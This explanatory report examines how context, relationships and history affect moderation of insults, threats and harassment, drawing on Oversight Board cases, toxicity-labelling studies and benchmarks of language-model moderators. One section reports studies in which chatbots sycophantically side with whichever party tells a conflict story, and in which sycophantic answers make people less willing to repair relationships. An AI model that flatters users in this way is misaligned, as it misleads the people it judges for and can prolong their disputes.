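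A human reviewer at Meta found no violation in the post, and Meta automatically closed the appeal without another review. Meta said in its case notice, *Content Targeting Human Rights Defender in Peru*, that the post did not break its rules on violence or on bullying and harassment.

Meta's rule on veiled threats, which the Oversight Board's *Content Targeting Human Rights Defender in Peru* (2025) describes, requires both a threat signal and a context signal. A threat signal can be a coded call to action or a coded statement made in retaliation. A context signal can be confirmation from local experts, information that the post could lead to imminent violence, or a report from the target.

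Meta read the picture as political criticism, a claim that the woman had "blood on her hands". It pointed out that she was smiling slightly and had no visible wounds. The Board replied that she was smiling because someone had altered a professional headshot, that the picture didn't show her hands, and that the blood ran as if from a head wound. For context, it cited the UN human rights office, which had documented La Resistencia's attacks on organisations the group accused of similar things. The Board unanimously overturned Meta's decision. Some members thought the picture and caption were a clear enough threat that the rule on veiled threats wasn't needed.

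The first reviewer could not have applied that rule, because Meta uses it only when a case reaches a specialist team. The Board found that ordinary reviewers had no power to pass the post on to that team either. Meta doesn't track how many posts it reviews for veiled threats, so the Board couldn't estimate how many it misses. The Board asked Meta to assess each year how many threats it leaves up and how much political speech it wrongly removes. It also suggested that Meta experiment with an automated tool to find possible veiled threats and queue them for the specialists.

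This case was easier to judge than the message about the front door would be. The post contained a bloodied face, and anyone who looked into La Resistencia could find its record. The message about the door has no visible threat signal. Under Meta's rule, a report from the target would count as context, but the target would also have to explain why a compliment was a threat, which they can't do through a report button with a fixed list of reasons.

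### Polite insults in Chinese

Mock politeness, in which polite words carry a hostile meaning, is the reverse of the friends' banter. Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether language models can recognise it in Chinese.

Zhang, Xiang and Liu (2026), in *The Mask of Civility*, collected 100 short exchanges, about 60 of them authentic and the rest simulated. Six models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek, labelled each one as polite, impolite or mock polite. Accuracy ranged from 70% to 91%, depending on the model and the prompt. A close analysis of one model's errors found that the model, Kimi, often mistook mock politeness for real politeness when the prompt contained no definitions. The paper concludes that definitions help, but compared with the plainest prompt, definitions alone raised the scores of three models, lowered those of two and left one unchanged. Most of these changes amounted to seven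 answers or fewer out of 100.

*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong et al., 2026) presents the larger benchmark, which uses the television drama *Empresses in the Palace*. In one scene, a consort congratulates a pregnant rival on her luck in conceiving within a few days. Everyone present knows that the Emperor has hardly visited the rival, so the remark hints that the child isn't his. The Empress recognises the insult, while a less astute consort takes it as sincere praise.

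Kang and colleagues used 47 hours of a commentator's line-by-line analysis to write 1,592 questions, and tested 34 models on the 791 public ones. The models chose the speaker's real intention from four options, chose what a particular listener privately concluded, described in their own words how every listener reacted, and classified the remark's politeness. Another model graded the descriptions. The table shows results, in percentages, for the three best of the 34 models and for a small model before and after training.

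| Model | Speaker's intention | One listener's conclusion | Every listener's reaction | Type of politeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73.2 | 79.6 | 58.4 | 89.6 | 73.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 74.5 | 78.8 | 53.3 | 89.6 | 72.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 72.4 | 67.9 | 53.4 | 77.4 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 41.4 | 34.2 | 26.9 | 32.1 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 66.1 | 67.5 | 27.4 | 67.9 | 56.7 |

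The best models nearly always recognised mock politeness, but they were much worse at describing how each person present would take it. A moderator needs both abilities, because the same remark can hurt one reader and go unnoticed by another.

Training improved the small model's multiple-choice answers but barely improved its descriptions of listeners' reactions. The researchers turned the commentary into 338 worked explanations, trained the model on them, and then used reinforcement learning to reward answers that matched the commentator's. Its multiple-choice score rose from 36.8% to 67.0%, and it also improved on Chinese and English tests of sarcasm and implied meaning that it had not been trained on.

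The effect of adding information to the prompt depended on the kind of information. On a separate set of questions, a textbook definition of mock politeness lowered the scores of all three models tested, by between 4.6 and 15.8 points. The full scene raised Gemma-4-31B by 3.7 points and the trained small model by 6.5, but lowered the untrained one by 3.3. A short excerpt from the commentary raised Gemma from 65.7% to 85.2%. The excerpt explained what the speaker was implying, so it came close to giving away the answer, but a target who explained a private reference would provide roughly the same kind of information.

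These scores probably overstate how well the models would handle a private chat. A drama has to give its viewers the backstory, or they would miss the insult too. This drama is also famous. When the researchers changed the characters' names, the accuracy of a large model, Qwen3.8-Max, fell from 67.9% to 58.2%, which suggests it had relied partly on what it already knew about the characters. A model could not draw on a published novel or 47 hours of commentary to understand the two players in the game.

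### Written rules and a group's recent talk

In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly against relying on what an operator writes in a prompt. They note that the same words mean different things in different communities, and that both the words and the norms keep changing. Human moderators keep up by arguing over hard cases, hearing appeals and revising the rules. A prompt reduces all of this to a fixed text, which a model interprets using the language it learned in training. Neumann and colleagues call that language a warped mirror of the past and conclude that AI "can only look backward".

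The researchers also object that the developer's instructions take priority over the operator's, so a rule in the prompt may be weaker than it appears. They add that volunteers who stop judging cases lose touch with their community. They want the model only to assist people, because it can't take responsibility for a decision.

The paper offers no experiment, and the argument about changing language is weaker against a model that also receives the group's recent messages. The prompt can include messages from this morning even if the model's training ended a year ago. If players started using "uninstall" as a greeting last week, a few dozen examples with friendly replies would probably be enough for a current model to detect the new meaning. An operator could supply those examples without rewriting the rules.

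Recent conversation would help less with an in-joke between two people, because the model would be joining late, like the overhearers who started listening after the pair had settled on short names. The drama results also suggest this, since the full scene added a few points at most, while an explanation of the remark added almost twenty. Researchers could test this fairly by collecting messages from real groups, asking the people involved what they had meant, and comparing a model given only the rules with one also given a week of conversation.

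More context wouldn't answer the objections about responsibility and about volunteers losing touch. It could also mislead the model, since a month of messages from the captain's team would make it look normal to insult newcomers.

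## How far context changes the verdict

To measure the effect of context, researchers show people a message with and without what came before it and count how often the verdicts differ. Most of these experiments use public comments, and many supply only one earlier comment. Participants usually judge toxicity, meaning rudeness or disrespect that might drive someone out of a discussion. Toxicity is broader than harassment because a toxic comment needn't have a target.

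### One earlier comment

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, took 250 random comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors argue about articles. One group of paid online workers saw each comment alone. Another group also saw the discussion's title and the parent comment, which is the one being answered. Three people in each group rated every comment, and the researchers averaged and rounded the ratings to get a yes-or-no label.

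The group without context called 11 comments toxic, and the group with context called 16 toxic. Thirteen labels (5.2%) differed between the groups. With context, nine comments went from harmless to toxic and four went the other way, so the toxic count rose by only five, or 2% of all comments.

Context can change many verdicts without changing how many messages a moderator flags. Suppose a moderator without context flags ten insults between friends and passes ten veiled threats. With context, it passes the insults and flags the threats. It has corrected twenty verdicts but still flags ten messages. A platform that tracked only the share of messages flagged would conclude that context made no difference.

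In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10,000 comments from news sites. They compared the share of raters who called a comment toxic when its parent comment was shown and when it wasn't. The share stayed the same for 66.1% of the comments, fell for 24.3% and rose for 9.6%. Most of these shifts were too small to change a yes-or-no label, which stayed the same for 94.7% of the comments.

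So seeing the parent comment mostly made news comments look less toxic, whereas it had mostly made Wikipedia comments look more toxic. Xenos and colleagues misstate the earlier result when they describe the two as consistent. Some of the shift in the news comments may come from more lenient raters, because the raters who saw the parent came from a different pool from those who didn't. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, reports an even larger gap for nearly the same set of comments. The original raters called 7.2% toxic, and the raters who saw the parent called 1.2% toxic. That six-point drop is larger than the 5.3% of labels that changed in the earlier count, so the two analyses must have drawn the line between toxic and harmless differently.

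*Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia, 2021) examined a dataset that largely avoids the problem of comparing labels from different groups of raters. Menini and colleagues had asked the same group to label about 8,000 tweets twice, three months apart, showing them each tweet alone the first time and with one to five earlier tweets the second time. The labels of 1,070 tweets changed, 81% of them from toxic to harmless.

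| Study | Messages | Context | Labels changed | Became toxic | Became harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | 250 Wikipedia comments | Parent and title | 5.2% | 3.6% | 1.6% |
| Xenos and colleagues | 10,000 news comments | Parent | 5.3% | Minority of changes | Majority of changes |
| Anuchitanukul and colleagues | About 8,000 tweets | 1–5 earlier tweets | 12% | About 2% | About 10% |

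Whether context makes raters harsher or more lenient probably depends on how people on each site write. Anuchitanukul and colleagues found that the tweets raters cleared after seeing context often contained swear words used for emphasis. Without context, raters may have reacted to the swearing. Wikipedia editors can be hostile in polite language. If one answers an insulting comment with "Great argument!", a rater who sees only the reply may take it as praise. No one has tested this explanation directly.

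One of the researchers also read all 1,070 changed tweets and judged why each label had changed. Context was needed in 55% of cases. In another 31%, the raters had made a mistake in one of the two rounds, sometimes because the context misled them. The remaining 14% were unclear even with the earlier tweets, usually because they referred to events outside the conversation, so the choice of label was arbitrary. These last tweets most resemble the message between the friends, since the thread doesn't contain the history that explains them.

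### Why 5% is not a small number

The 5% figure is a share of all comments, most of which are obviously harmless with or without context. It can therefore understate how much context matters to a moderator, who mainly needs to know how often context changes the verdict on messages that might break the rules.

In the Wikipedia experiment, context cleared 4 of the 11 comments that raters had called toxic without it. Of the 16 comments that raters called toxic with context, 9 had looked harmless alone. These numbers are tiny, but a study of tweets shows a similar pattern. Nouri, Cointet and Clavel (2025), in *Graphically Speaking*, report that context reduced the share of tweets labelled abusive from 18% to 10%. Combined with the number of changed labels, this means that the second round, which included context, cleared roughly 60% of the tweets flagged in the first.

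Part of that 60% is noise. With only three raters per tweet, some borderline labels would change in a second round even if the raters saw the same thing. A better experiment would also have a group rate the tweets twice without context, and subtract that group's label changes from the total.

We also can't learn from these experiments how much a real history would change the verdict, because raters saw only one parent comment. A parent comment can explain what a phrase refers to. For example, "Keep the hell out" looks hostile until the rater learns that someone had just asked for the title of a "hell out" movie. But a single comment reveals little about how two people normally treat each other.

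In another example from Xenos and colleagues, one commenter wrote, "Oh Don you are soooo predictable", and another answered, "oh Chuckie you are such a tattle tale". About 37% of raters who saw only the answer called it toxic, compared with 80% of those who saw both comments. The nicknames suggest that the two had met before. They might have been old sparring partners who enjoyed the exchange, or one might have been following the other around the site for weeks. Seeing the parent comment made raters more likely to judge the reply hostile, but it didn't give them the information to distinguish between these possibilities.

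Showing human raters more of the thread doesn't always help. In early trials, Pavlopoulos and colleagues found that workers who received several earlier comments tended to ignore them all. The researchers settled on showing one parent comment, and had workers compare its toxicity with the reply's to check that they had read it. Even a rater who reads everything is an outsider to the conversation, like the overhearers in Schober and Clark's experiment.

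### What classifiers gain from the thread

Pavlopoulos and colleagues labelled another 20,000 Wikipedia comments, half of them with context, and trained several classifiers on them. The classifiers given the parent comment were no more accurate than those without it.

The follow-up study suggests why. Xenos and colleagues tested Perspective, Google's widely used toxicity detector, with and without the parent comment. Including the parent made no visible difference across the whole set. It reduced errors only on comments that people had rated noticeably differently when shown the context, and these were too rare to affect the average. Even with the parent, Perspective made more errors on these comments than on others.

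Xenos and colleagues then trained a model to predict which comments people would rate differently in context. Given one context-sensitive comment and one that wasn't, the model ranked the sensitive one higher about 80% of the time, without seeing either parent comment. This is encouraging for moderation, because a model may be able to identify which comments need more context before anyone looks for it.

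At the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Nouri and colleagues argued that earlier classifiers were given conversations in the wrong form. Many systems join the earlier comments into one long text, which obscures who is replying to whom. Nouri and colleagues instead represented each conversation as a graph, with comments as points and replies as links between them. The model repeatedly updates its representation of each comment using the comments linked to it. After one round, the representation includes information from the comment's immediate neighbours, and after three rounds, from comments up to three links away.

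In one of their examples, annotators called the reply "No u" abusive because it belonged to a chain of replies that had started with a homophobic insult three steps earlier. Models that used only one or two rounds missed it, and models that used three or more caught it.

The researchers measured performance with F1, a score that is high only when both precision and recall are high. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are abusive, and recall is the share of abusive messages that the model flags. On Reddit comments from forums known for abuse, a model given only the comment scored 74.5%, one given the pasted thread scored 74.2%, and the graph model scored 76.2%.

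This dataset's annotators read the full threads and noted when they needed the context to reach their verdict. They needed it for about a third of the abusive comments. The graph raised accuracy on these from 70.7% to 74.1%, and on the other comments by nearly as much, from 81.7% to 84.2%. So some of the gain probably came from general clues, such as abuse tending to attract more abuse, rather than from understanding what a particular reply meant. Such clues could count against two friends who insult each other in a long, cheerful thread.

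### Language models and the word "you"

These classifiers were small models, and current language models can follow a long conversation much better. But Yue tested seven language models on news comments and found that all of them flagged too many harmless comments that address someone as "you", a bias that matters when judging insults between people.

The effect was large for Claude Haiku 5.5. Among comments that the crowd considered harmless, it flagged 12% of those without a second-person word and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% respectively. Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". To check that the word was responsible, Yue changed only the pronouns in clearly harmless replies from deep in the threads. Haiku then flagged 19.5% of them, down from 28.4%.

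Showing Haiku the parent comment did not fix this. When both the parent and the reply addressed someone, Haiku flagged 36% of the harmless replies at the start of a thread and 50% of those five or more levels down. Changing the pronouns in both comments helped only a little, so something else about back-and-forth exchanges also led the model to flag harmless replies. Haiku had the same bias towards flagging comments containing "you" on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia, even when the prompt used each dataset's own definition of abuse.

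Teasing between two people consists almost entirely of "you" messages. Before adding more history to the prompt, an operator should check whether the model treats a long run of these messages as evidence of hostility. If it does, ten years of messages between two friends could make the model more likely to flag them.

### Telling the model about the relationship

An operator could instead give the model a short description of the two people's relationship. Jurgens, Seth and colleagues (2023) built a dataset to test this in *Your spouse needs professional help*. Annotators read a message and a relationship, such as boss to employee, siblings or rivals, and judged whether the listener would feel offended or uncomfortable. They skipped pairings where no one would plausibly send the message. The dataset contains 12,236 judgements covering 5,299 messages and 49 relationships.

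For example, the annotators accepted "Sorry, were we 2-0 against you? I forget." from a rival but not from a sports teammate. They also thought "you are so dumb" was probably a joke between siblings or best friends, but inappropriate in many other relationships.

The best model reached an F1 of about 0.70 at identifying inappropriate messages. Random guessing scored 0.40, and Perspective, which can't take the relationship into account, scored 0.16. The model did worst in relationships where almost any message is acceptable, including friends and siblings. The researchers suggest that the line between teasing and hurting is hard to learn in these relationships. That is plausible, but F1 also tends to be lower when few messages are inappropriate, so the low scores don't prove that the model was worse at judging messages between friends than messages at work.

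The researchers then ran this model on 47,801 lines of film dialogue and changed the relationship attached to each line. Excluding enemy relationships, the model classified about 19% of the lines that were appropriate in their original relationship as inappropriate in a different one. This suggests that relationships matter, but it is a weak estimate of how often they matter in a chat, because screenwriters choose lines for drama and the model leans towards classifying messages as inappropriate.

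Two annotators rated the same messages, and the researchers measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Their agreement was 0.46 at first. When the annotators went through their disagreements, they found that many came from reading the message differently. For example, "At least you called him by his correct name" could be encouragement after a mistake or a dig at the listener. After they settled what each message meant and revised their ratings, their agreement rose to 0.92.

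This suggests that people who know what a message means will mostly agree on whether it is acceptable in a given relationship. But the figure probably overstates how much agreement to expect in moderation. The two annotators had held sessions to align their norms before they started, and they may have persuaded each other about what is acceptable as well as what the messages meant.

They also had only a relationship label in place of the pair's real past. "Best friend" describes what best friends are usually like. It fits both the friends and the hurt friend, who has started to dread the nightly insults. It may also fit the persecution, if the two used to be close and nobody has updated the label. Jurgens and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset leaves out the history of the people involved. A moderator can use a relationship label to judge which readings are likely, but not whether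 this pair is an exception.

### Harassment in teenagers' private messages

Personal history matters most in private chats, which researchers rarely get access to. *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (Lu, Ishfaq and colleagues, 2025) uses 80,053 Instagram messages donated by 26 teenagers, some of whom had risk factors for suicide.

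Seven young adults labelled part of the collection. Two of them judged each message after reading the ten messages before it, and a third settled any disagreement. The two labellers gave the same verdict 97.2% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgements were reliable. Nearly all the messages were harmless, so two people who flagged a few at random would also agree nearly all the time.

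Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It asks how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the labellers achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Lu and colleagues report a kappa of only 0.112, which implies that the labellers would agree about 96.85% of the time by chance alone. Their actual agreement was 0.35 percentage points higher, about a ninth of the 3.15-point gap between chance and perfect agreement.

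If the two labellers flagged messages equally often, these figures imply that, out of 14,604 messages, both saw harassment in roughly 30 and only one saw it in roughly 410. So even when they could see ten earlier messages, the labellers agreed on very little of the harassment, though they agreed on most of the ordinary chat.

The researchers removed the donors' own messages and three others that served as examples in the prompts, which left 7,525 messages for the test. The labellers had marked 40 of these as harassment. The moderator was Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, which received each message along with the 50 before it. It judged every message once, then checked those it had flagged again, more cautiously. The second check cut the false alarms from 156 to 109.

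| | Labelled harassment | Labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Model flagged it | 24 | 109 |
| Model passed it | 16 | 7,376 |

The model was right about 98.3% of the messages. A moderator that never flagged anything would be right about 99.5%, so accuracy is useless here. Precision and recall are much more informative:

- Precision is 24 / (24 + 109) = 0.18. Fewer than one in five flagged messages were harassment.
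- Recall is 24 / (24 + 16) = 0.60. The model found three in five of the harassing messages.
- F1 is 2 × 0.18 × 0.60 / (0.18 + 0.60) = 0.28.

The precision is low even though the model wrongly flagged only 1.5% of harmless messages, because there were 187 harmless messages for every harassing one. False alarms therefore outnumbered correct flags. This might be tolerable if the system only offered quiet support to the recipient. If it punished senders, more than 80% of the punishments would be wrong by the labellers' standard.

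The system did better than two classifiers built for public posts, which had F1 scores of 0.14 and 0.23. But the classifiers were different kinds of model and also had less context, so the comparison can't show how much the 50 earlier messages helped. The researchers also revised their prompts dozens of times, checking the results on the same messages they used for the final test, so the system's scores would probably be lower on new conversations.

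The labels have problems too. The labellers saw ten earlier messages and the model saw fifty, so some of its "errors" may come from having more context. The definition also included hostility towards people outside the conversation. The harassing messages the model missed included one calling some people idiotic and one about having loathed someone for years. Remarks like these may be cruel gossip, but a teenager who receives them from a friend is not necessarily the target.

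The researchers also had the model write replies to harassing messages. Evaluators found these more helpful than the teenagers' own replies in about 80% of cases, but thought they sounded less natural. Nobody sent the model's replies, so the test couldn't measure whether they would have calmed anyone down.

Even a high kappa would not have been enough to trust the model. In a sample of Yue's news comments, one version of Haiku agreed with the crowd better than Google's Gemma model did (kappa 0.31 versus 0.26). But toxicity rose deeper in a thread according to Haiku's labels, and fell according to the crowd's and Gemma's. Kappa counts all errors together, so it doesn't show whether a model keeps making the same mistake about the same kind of message.

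### Labels from outsiders

The teenagers who donated the Instagram messages did not label them, and another study suggests that this matters a lot. In *Personally Targeted Risk vs. Humor*, Park, Gracie and colleagues (2024) asked young people to donate private Instagram conversations and flag what had made them or someone else feel uncomfortable or unsafe. Research assistants, mostly a few years older, then reviewed the same conversations using the same definition.

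The researchers analysed 674 images, videos and other media messages that the young people, the assistants or both had flagged. The young people had flagged 41 and the assistants 645, including 12 that both had flagged. If we treat the young people's flags as correct, the assistants had a precision of about 2% and a recall of about 29%. The assistants often flagged sexual jokes between friends. The young people were more likely to flag harassment aimed at them personally and unwanted approaches from strangers.

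The young people may have forgotten things or grown used to behaviour that was harming them, and the assistants were looking for risk in every conversation, so we shouldn't treat the young people's flags as definitive. Still, a model trained on the assistants' labels would learn to interrupt many jokes and learn little from the messages that upset the recipients.

Outsiders can also err in the other direction. *You Don't Know How I Feel*, by Kim, Razi and colleagues, compared two ways of labelling posts on TalkLife, a peer-support site. Users had chosen a category such as "Bullying" or "Family" when posting, and five students later categorised 2,000 of the posts. Models trained on the students' labels found the obvious cases, which gave them higher precision but lower recall. Models trained on the users' labels found more of the posts about bullying, including those that didn't mention it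 explicitly. However, these posts describe bullying to sympathetic strangers, so they differ from the hostile messages a moderator has to judge.

### Missing facts and differing standards

More history would resolve some disagreements but not others. It would probably show whether two players are friends or one is persecuting the other. But two moderators who know everything about the captain's team could still disagree about standards, such as whether newcomers should put up with the insults.

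*Agent-Based User-Adaptive Filtering for Categorized Harassing Communication* (Rahaman and Sen, 2026) gives some idea of how widely standards vary. The paper was published in March 2026, but it revises a 2019 workshop paper and uses the same data. About 360 paid online workers each read 75 tweets, rated how harassing they were, and said whether they would want to filter them from their own feed. Five workers judged each tweet, and there were about 26,500 responses in total.

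| How five people split on filtering a tweet | Share of tweets | Share if each person flipped a coin |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 18% | 6% |
| 4 to 1 | 38% | 31% |
| 3 to 2 | 45% | 63% |

People agreed more often than they would by chance, but not by much. Some workers filtered none of their 75 tweets, and others filtered all 75. The researchers trained a separate filter on each person's choices, and for nearly everyone it predicted those choices better than a general filter trained on the whole crowd. But most of the personal filters were only slightly better than a crude rule that filtered everything for people who usually chose to filter and nothing for the rest. Much of the variation therefore seems to come from how much unpleasantness each person tolerates overall.

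The workers also didn't know who had written the tweets or what had happened before, and two people may have imagined different backgrounds for the same insult. But the question was about what they wanted to see, and someone who dislikes reading insults may want to filter the friends' banter even after learning that it is banter.

Neither this study nor the one by Jurgens and colleagues measures what share of disagreement history would remove. The two annotators who reached 0.92 had agreed on norms in advance and were judging how a listener would feel, while the tweet readers had no agreed norms and were stating their own preferences. To separate the effect of missing history from that of differing standards, researchers could ask a varied group to judge real exchanges, then to judge them again with the full history. Any remaining disagreement would mostly be about standards.

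Most datasets use the majority vote as the right answer, which hides this problem. If three people want to filter a tweet and two don't, the tweet is labelled "filter", and a model that predicts "don't filter" is marked wrong. By Rahaman and Sen's figures, even a model that always predicted the majority correctly would agree with an individual reader only about 75% of the time.

A platform can avoid some of this disagreement by letting people choose what they see, such as whether to hide insults. But personal filters don't help with deciding whether to ban the captain, because the platform has to make a single decision and the captain and the newcomer want different ones.

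## Feuds, provocation and repeated small acts

The captain and the newcomer want different decisions, but they could probably agree on what the captain wrote and when the insults began. The two players in the quarrel might disagree about how theirs began. The target would say it started with "you're useless, never come back", while the sender would say it started earlier that evening, when the target mocked the sender's stammer on a voice call. The target might then bring up something from last week.

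Two people in a feud divide the same continuous exchange into causes and responses differently. The communication theorists Paul Watzlawick, Janet Beavin and Don Jackson call this division the punctuation of events. Krimpedia's *Discrepant punctuation* reproduces their example of a married couple, in which the husband withdraws because his wife nags, and she nags because he withdraws. Each act responds to the one before it and provokes the next, so nothing in the sequence marks the beginning. The first entry in a moderator's log is therefore not necessarily where the feud started.

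Both sides may be sincere. *He Who Cast the First Stone Probably Didn't* (Gilbert, 2006) describes an experiment in which William Swann and colleagues had pairs of volunteers play world leaders deciding whether to launch a nuclear strike. Afterwards the researchers showed them statements from the conversation and asked what had come just before and just after each one. People remembered what had led to their own statements, and how they had replied to their partner's.

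People can also sincerely believe that the other side hit harder. In *Two Eyes for an Eye*, Shergill, Bays and colleagues had six pairs of people take turns pressing on each other's fingers, and told each person to match the force they had just felt. The force rose by an average of 38% per turn, which over eight turns makes a press about 13 times as strong. The researchers attribute this to people feeling a force less when they produce it themselves. That effect has no obvious counterpart in typed insults, but the experiment shows that an exchange can escalate even when both sides are trying to keep it level.

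*Victim and perpetrator accounts of interpersonal conflict* (1990) compared people's stories about being angered with stories about angering someone else. Victims described a long history with continuing harm, while perpetrators tended to describe a single incident that was over. The stories can't show which side was more accurate, but they fit the idea that some people put up with a series of provocations and finally respond to all of them at once, which looks to the other person like an overreaction to one small thing.

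In a feud, a moderator that judges only the latest message will blame whoever wrote the latest insult. Many systems work this way even when they can see more. Lu and colleagues gave their model the earlier conversation but told it to label only the last message. One of their prompts added that apparently harmful words targeting someone are "definitely" harassment.

### Four policies for the quarrel

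The simplest policy is to punish whoever sent the worst message. The moderator finds that "you're useless, never come back" is an insult and "lol" isn't, and warns the person who sent the insult. Players know in advance what will get them into trouble, and nobody can escape a penalty by claiming they were provoked earlier. The policy also discourages retorts, which keep feuds going. But the worst message in the record may not be the worst thing anyone did. Here, the target of the insult had mocked a stammer on an unrecorded call, and gets no penalty. If retorts tend to be harsher than the remarks that provoked them, this policy will regularly punish the person who was provoked.

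Punishing both players spares the moderator from deciding when the quarrel began. A player also gains less by goading a rival into a retort, because both are penalised. There is some evidence that targets and perpetrators overlap. In *Dark Personality Traits and Online Toxicity* (2025), Reddit users who reported being targets of toxic behaviour also tended to write more toxic comments, though the correlation doesn't establish whether they provoke people, hit back or just spend time in hostile forums. The serious objection is that someone who snaps once after a month of persecution gets the same penalty as the persecutor, and learns not to report it next time. Punishing both is also hard to justify in the quarrel, where the target's only visible message is "lol", because the moderator would have to punish the target for laughing, or for a voice call it knows about only from the sender.

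A moderator could instead try to find out who started it. This fits most people's sense of fairness. Gilbert notes that "he hit me first" is an acceptable excuse in virtually every society. It would also take the mockery of the stammer seriously. But the two players will disagree about when it started, and the evidence may be on another service or gone. Even an agreed starting point wouldn't settle the matter. People who consider identical wrongs often disagree about whether revenge is justified, according to *Investigating Relationships Between Moral Foundations and Support for Revenge* (2026).

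Investigators also tend to hear only one side. In *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial*, a study of how communities on the chat service Discord handle reports, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) note that moderators rarely involve the reported person. An AI moderator could easily question both players, but it might agree with each of them. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) gave chatbots 1,000 conflicts, each told once from each side, and asked whether the narrator was at fault. DeepSeek cleared both narrators in 43% of the conflicts on its consumer website, and in 82.3% through the programming interface that developers use. The model judged each side's story separately, so a moderator given both stories in one prompt might do better.

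Too much sympathy could also prolong the feud. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people who received sycophantic answers became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

The remaining policy is to separate the two without assigning blame, for example by hiding their messages from each other for a day and keeping them out of the same match. The moderator doesn't need to know their history, and both players get time to calm down. That time may help, because the University of Chicago's *Why fight?* describes research that traced escalation more often to gut reactions than to strategy. Separation is also milder than a ban. *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots* (2026) warns that exclusion can lead to a spiral of retaliation, and proposes automated bystanders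 that step in without removing anything.

However, separating people isn't neutral if they are on the same team and one of them has to leave. It also treats persecutor and target alike, so the persecutor keeps a clean record and can return under a new name or move on to someone else.

We think the best first step in the quarrel is to separate the people involved, because that is easy to reverse if it is a mistake. The moderator can still punish a message that would be unacceptable whatever came before it, such as a threat of violence. It can leave deciding who started the quarrel for cases where a serious penalty depends on the answer and someone can supply evidence.

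### The "cowardly bot" case

On 24 January 2021, a Facebook user in Russia posted pictures and a video of the previous day's protests supporting the imprisoned opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The Oversight Board's *Pro-Navalny protests in Russia* describes the argument that followed and calls the two main participants the Protest Critic and the Protester.

The Critic wrote that the protesters in Moscow were all schoolchildren, mentally "slow" and "shamelessly used". When several people objected, the Critic replied repeatedly, calling Navalny a "pocket clown", saying his supporters had no self-respect, and calling people who had brought their grandparents to the protests "morons". The Protester then joined in, saying that they were elderly, had marched in St Petersburg alongside other elderly and disabled people, and were proud of the young protesters. They said the Critic was wrong to think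 anyone had manipulated these young people, and ended by calling the Critic a "cowardly bot".

The Critic reported the comment, and Facebook removed it. Facebook's rules protected private adults from "negative character claims", but only if the target made the report. The company decided that "cowardly" was such a claim and that "bot" wasn't. The Protester appealed, and Facebook reviewed the comment within four minutes and upheld the removal. The company told the Board that it weighs free expression against safety when it drafts its rules, so that moderators can judge only the item in front of them.

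The Board accepted that Facebook had followed its rule but still ordered it to restore the comment. It found that the rule did not account for the political subject, the heated tone or the Critic's own insults, which were no milder than the Protester's. The comment was not part of a series of attacks, and there was no sign that the Protester had more power than the Critic. The Board also noted that the Critic could have blocked or muted the Protester, which would have restricted speech less than removing the comment did. Blocking or muting is close to the policy of separation, except that the person who felt insulted has to do it.

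The Critic insulted the protesters first, but only as a group, so the two could still disagree about who started the argument. The Critic could say that the Protester was the first to make it personal, while the Protester, as a member of that group, could say that "cowardly bot" was a reply. Facebook's rule counted someone as targeted only if the content referred to them by name, so applying it meant accepting the Critic's version without examining it.

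One part of the Board's reasoning is weak. The Board judged that the insult probably did the Critic little harm, because the Critic had felt safe enough to insult others. But it hadn't invited the Critic to make a statement, and people who insult others can still be hurt.

Unlike in the quarrel, the decisive evidence here was all in the public thread, but Facebook's procedure required reviewers to ignore it. The company restored the comment, but in Meta's *Case on a comment related to the January 2021 protests in Russia* (2021) it resisted asking ordinary reviewers to weigh social and political context, arguing that this could make decisions more subjective and that extra information might slow reviews without making them more accurate. Speed is less of an obstacle for a language model, which can read such a thread in seconds, but the concern about accuracy remains.

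### When people accused of harassment call it criticism

The Protester told the Board that the comment wasn't offensive and simply refuted false claims. People accused of harassment often describe their conduct this way. For *The View from the Other Side* (2017), Jhaver, Chan and Bruckman interviewed 13 users of Kotaku in Action, a Reddit forum for supporters of GamerGate. This online movement began in 2014, and newspapers often portrayed it as a misogynistic hate group. Its opponents had received death and rape threats, and strangers had published their personal details.

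All 13 said they didn't harass anyone. They reserved the word for things like stalking, death threats, and making new accounts to reach someone who had blocked the old ones. Many complained that opponents called ordinary disagreement harassment to shut it down. One described asking for statistics during a debate and getting blocked.

Jhaver and colleagues conclude that people classify a hostile message by how intense it is and whether they think it is justified. If people think the target deserved it, they call a mild message criticism and an intense one public shaming. If not, they call a mild message an insult and an intense one harassment. Two people can therefore read the same complete record and disagree about what to call a message because only one of them thinks the target deserved it. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) lists revenge, rebutting others and seeking social justice among the motives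 for toxic behaviour, and all three can make an attack feel justified.

These interviews are good evidence of how the members saw themselves, but not of what they did. The members had volunteered to talk to academics, and some were much ruder on Twitter than in their interviews. The researchers also say they couldn't determine how common harassers were in the forum.

A moderator can partly avoid arguing about whether behaviour was justified by concentrating on what people did. Foley and Gurakar (2022) tried this on Patio, a small chat platform for American college students, and described it in *Backlash or Bullying?*, a case study in the Journal of Online Trust and Safety. Some users who had spread misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines, or had only said they didn't want one, reported others for bullying them in response. Patio wanted to allow the criticism without letting people abuse anyone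 who was wrong about vaccines.

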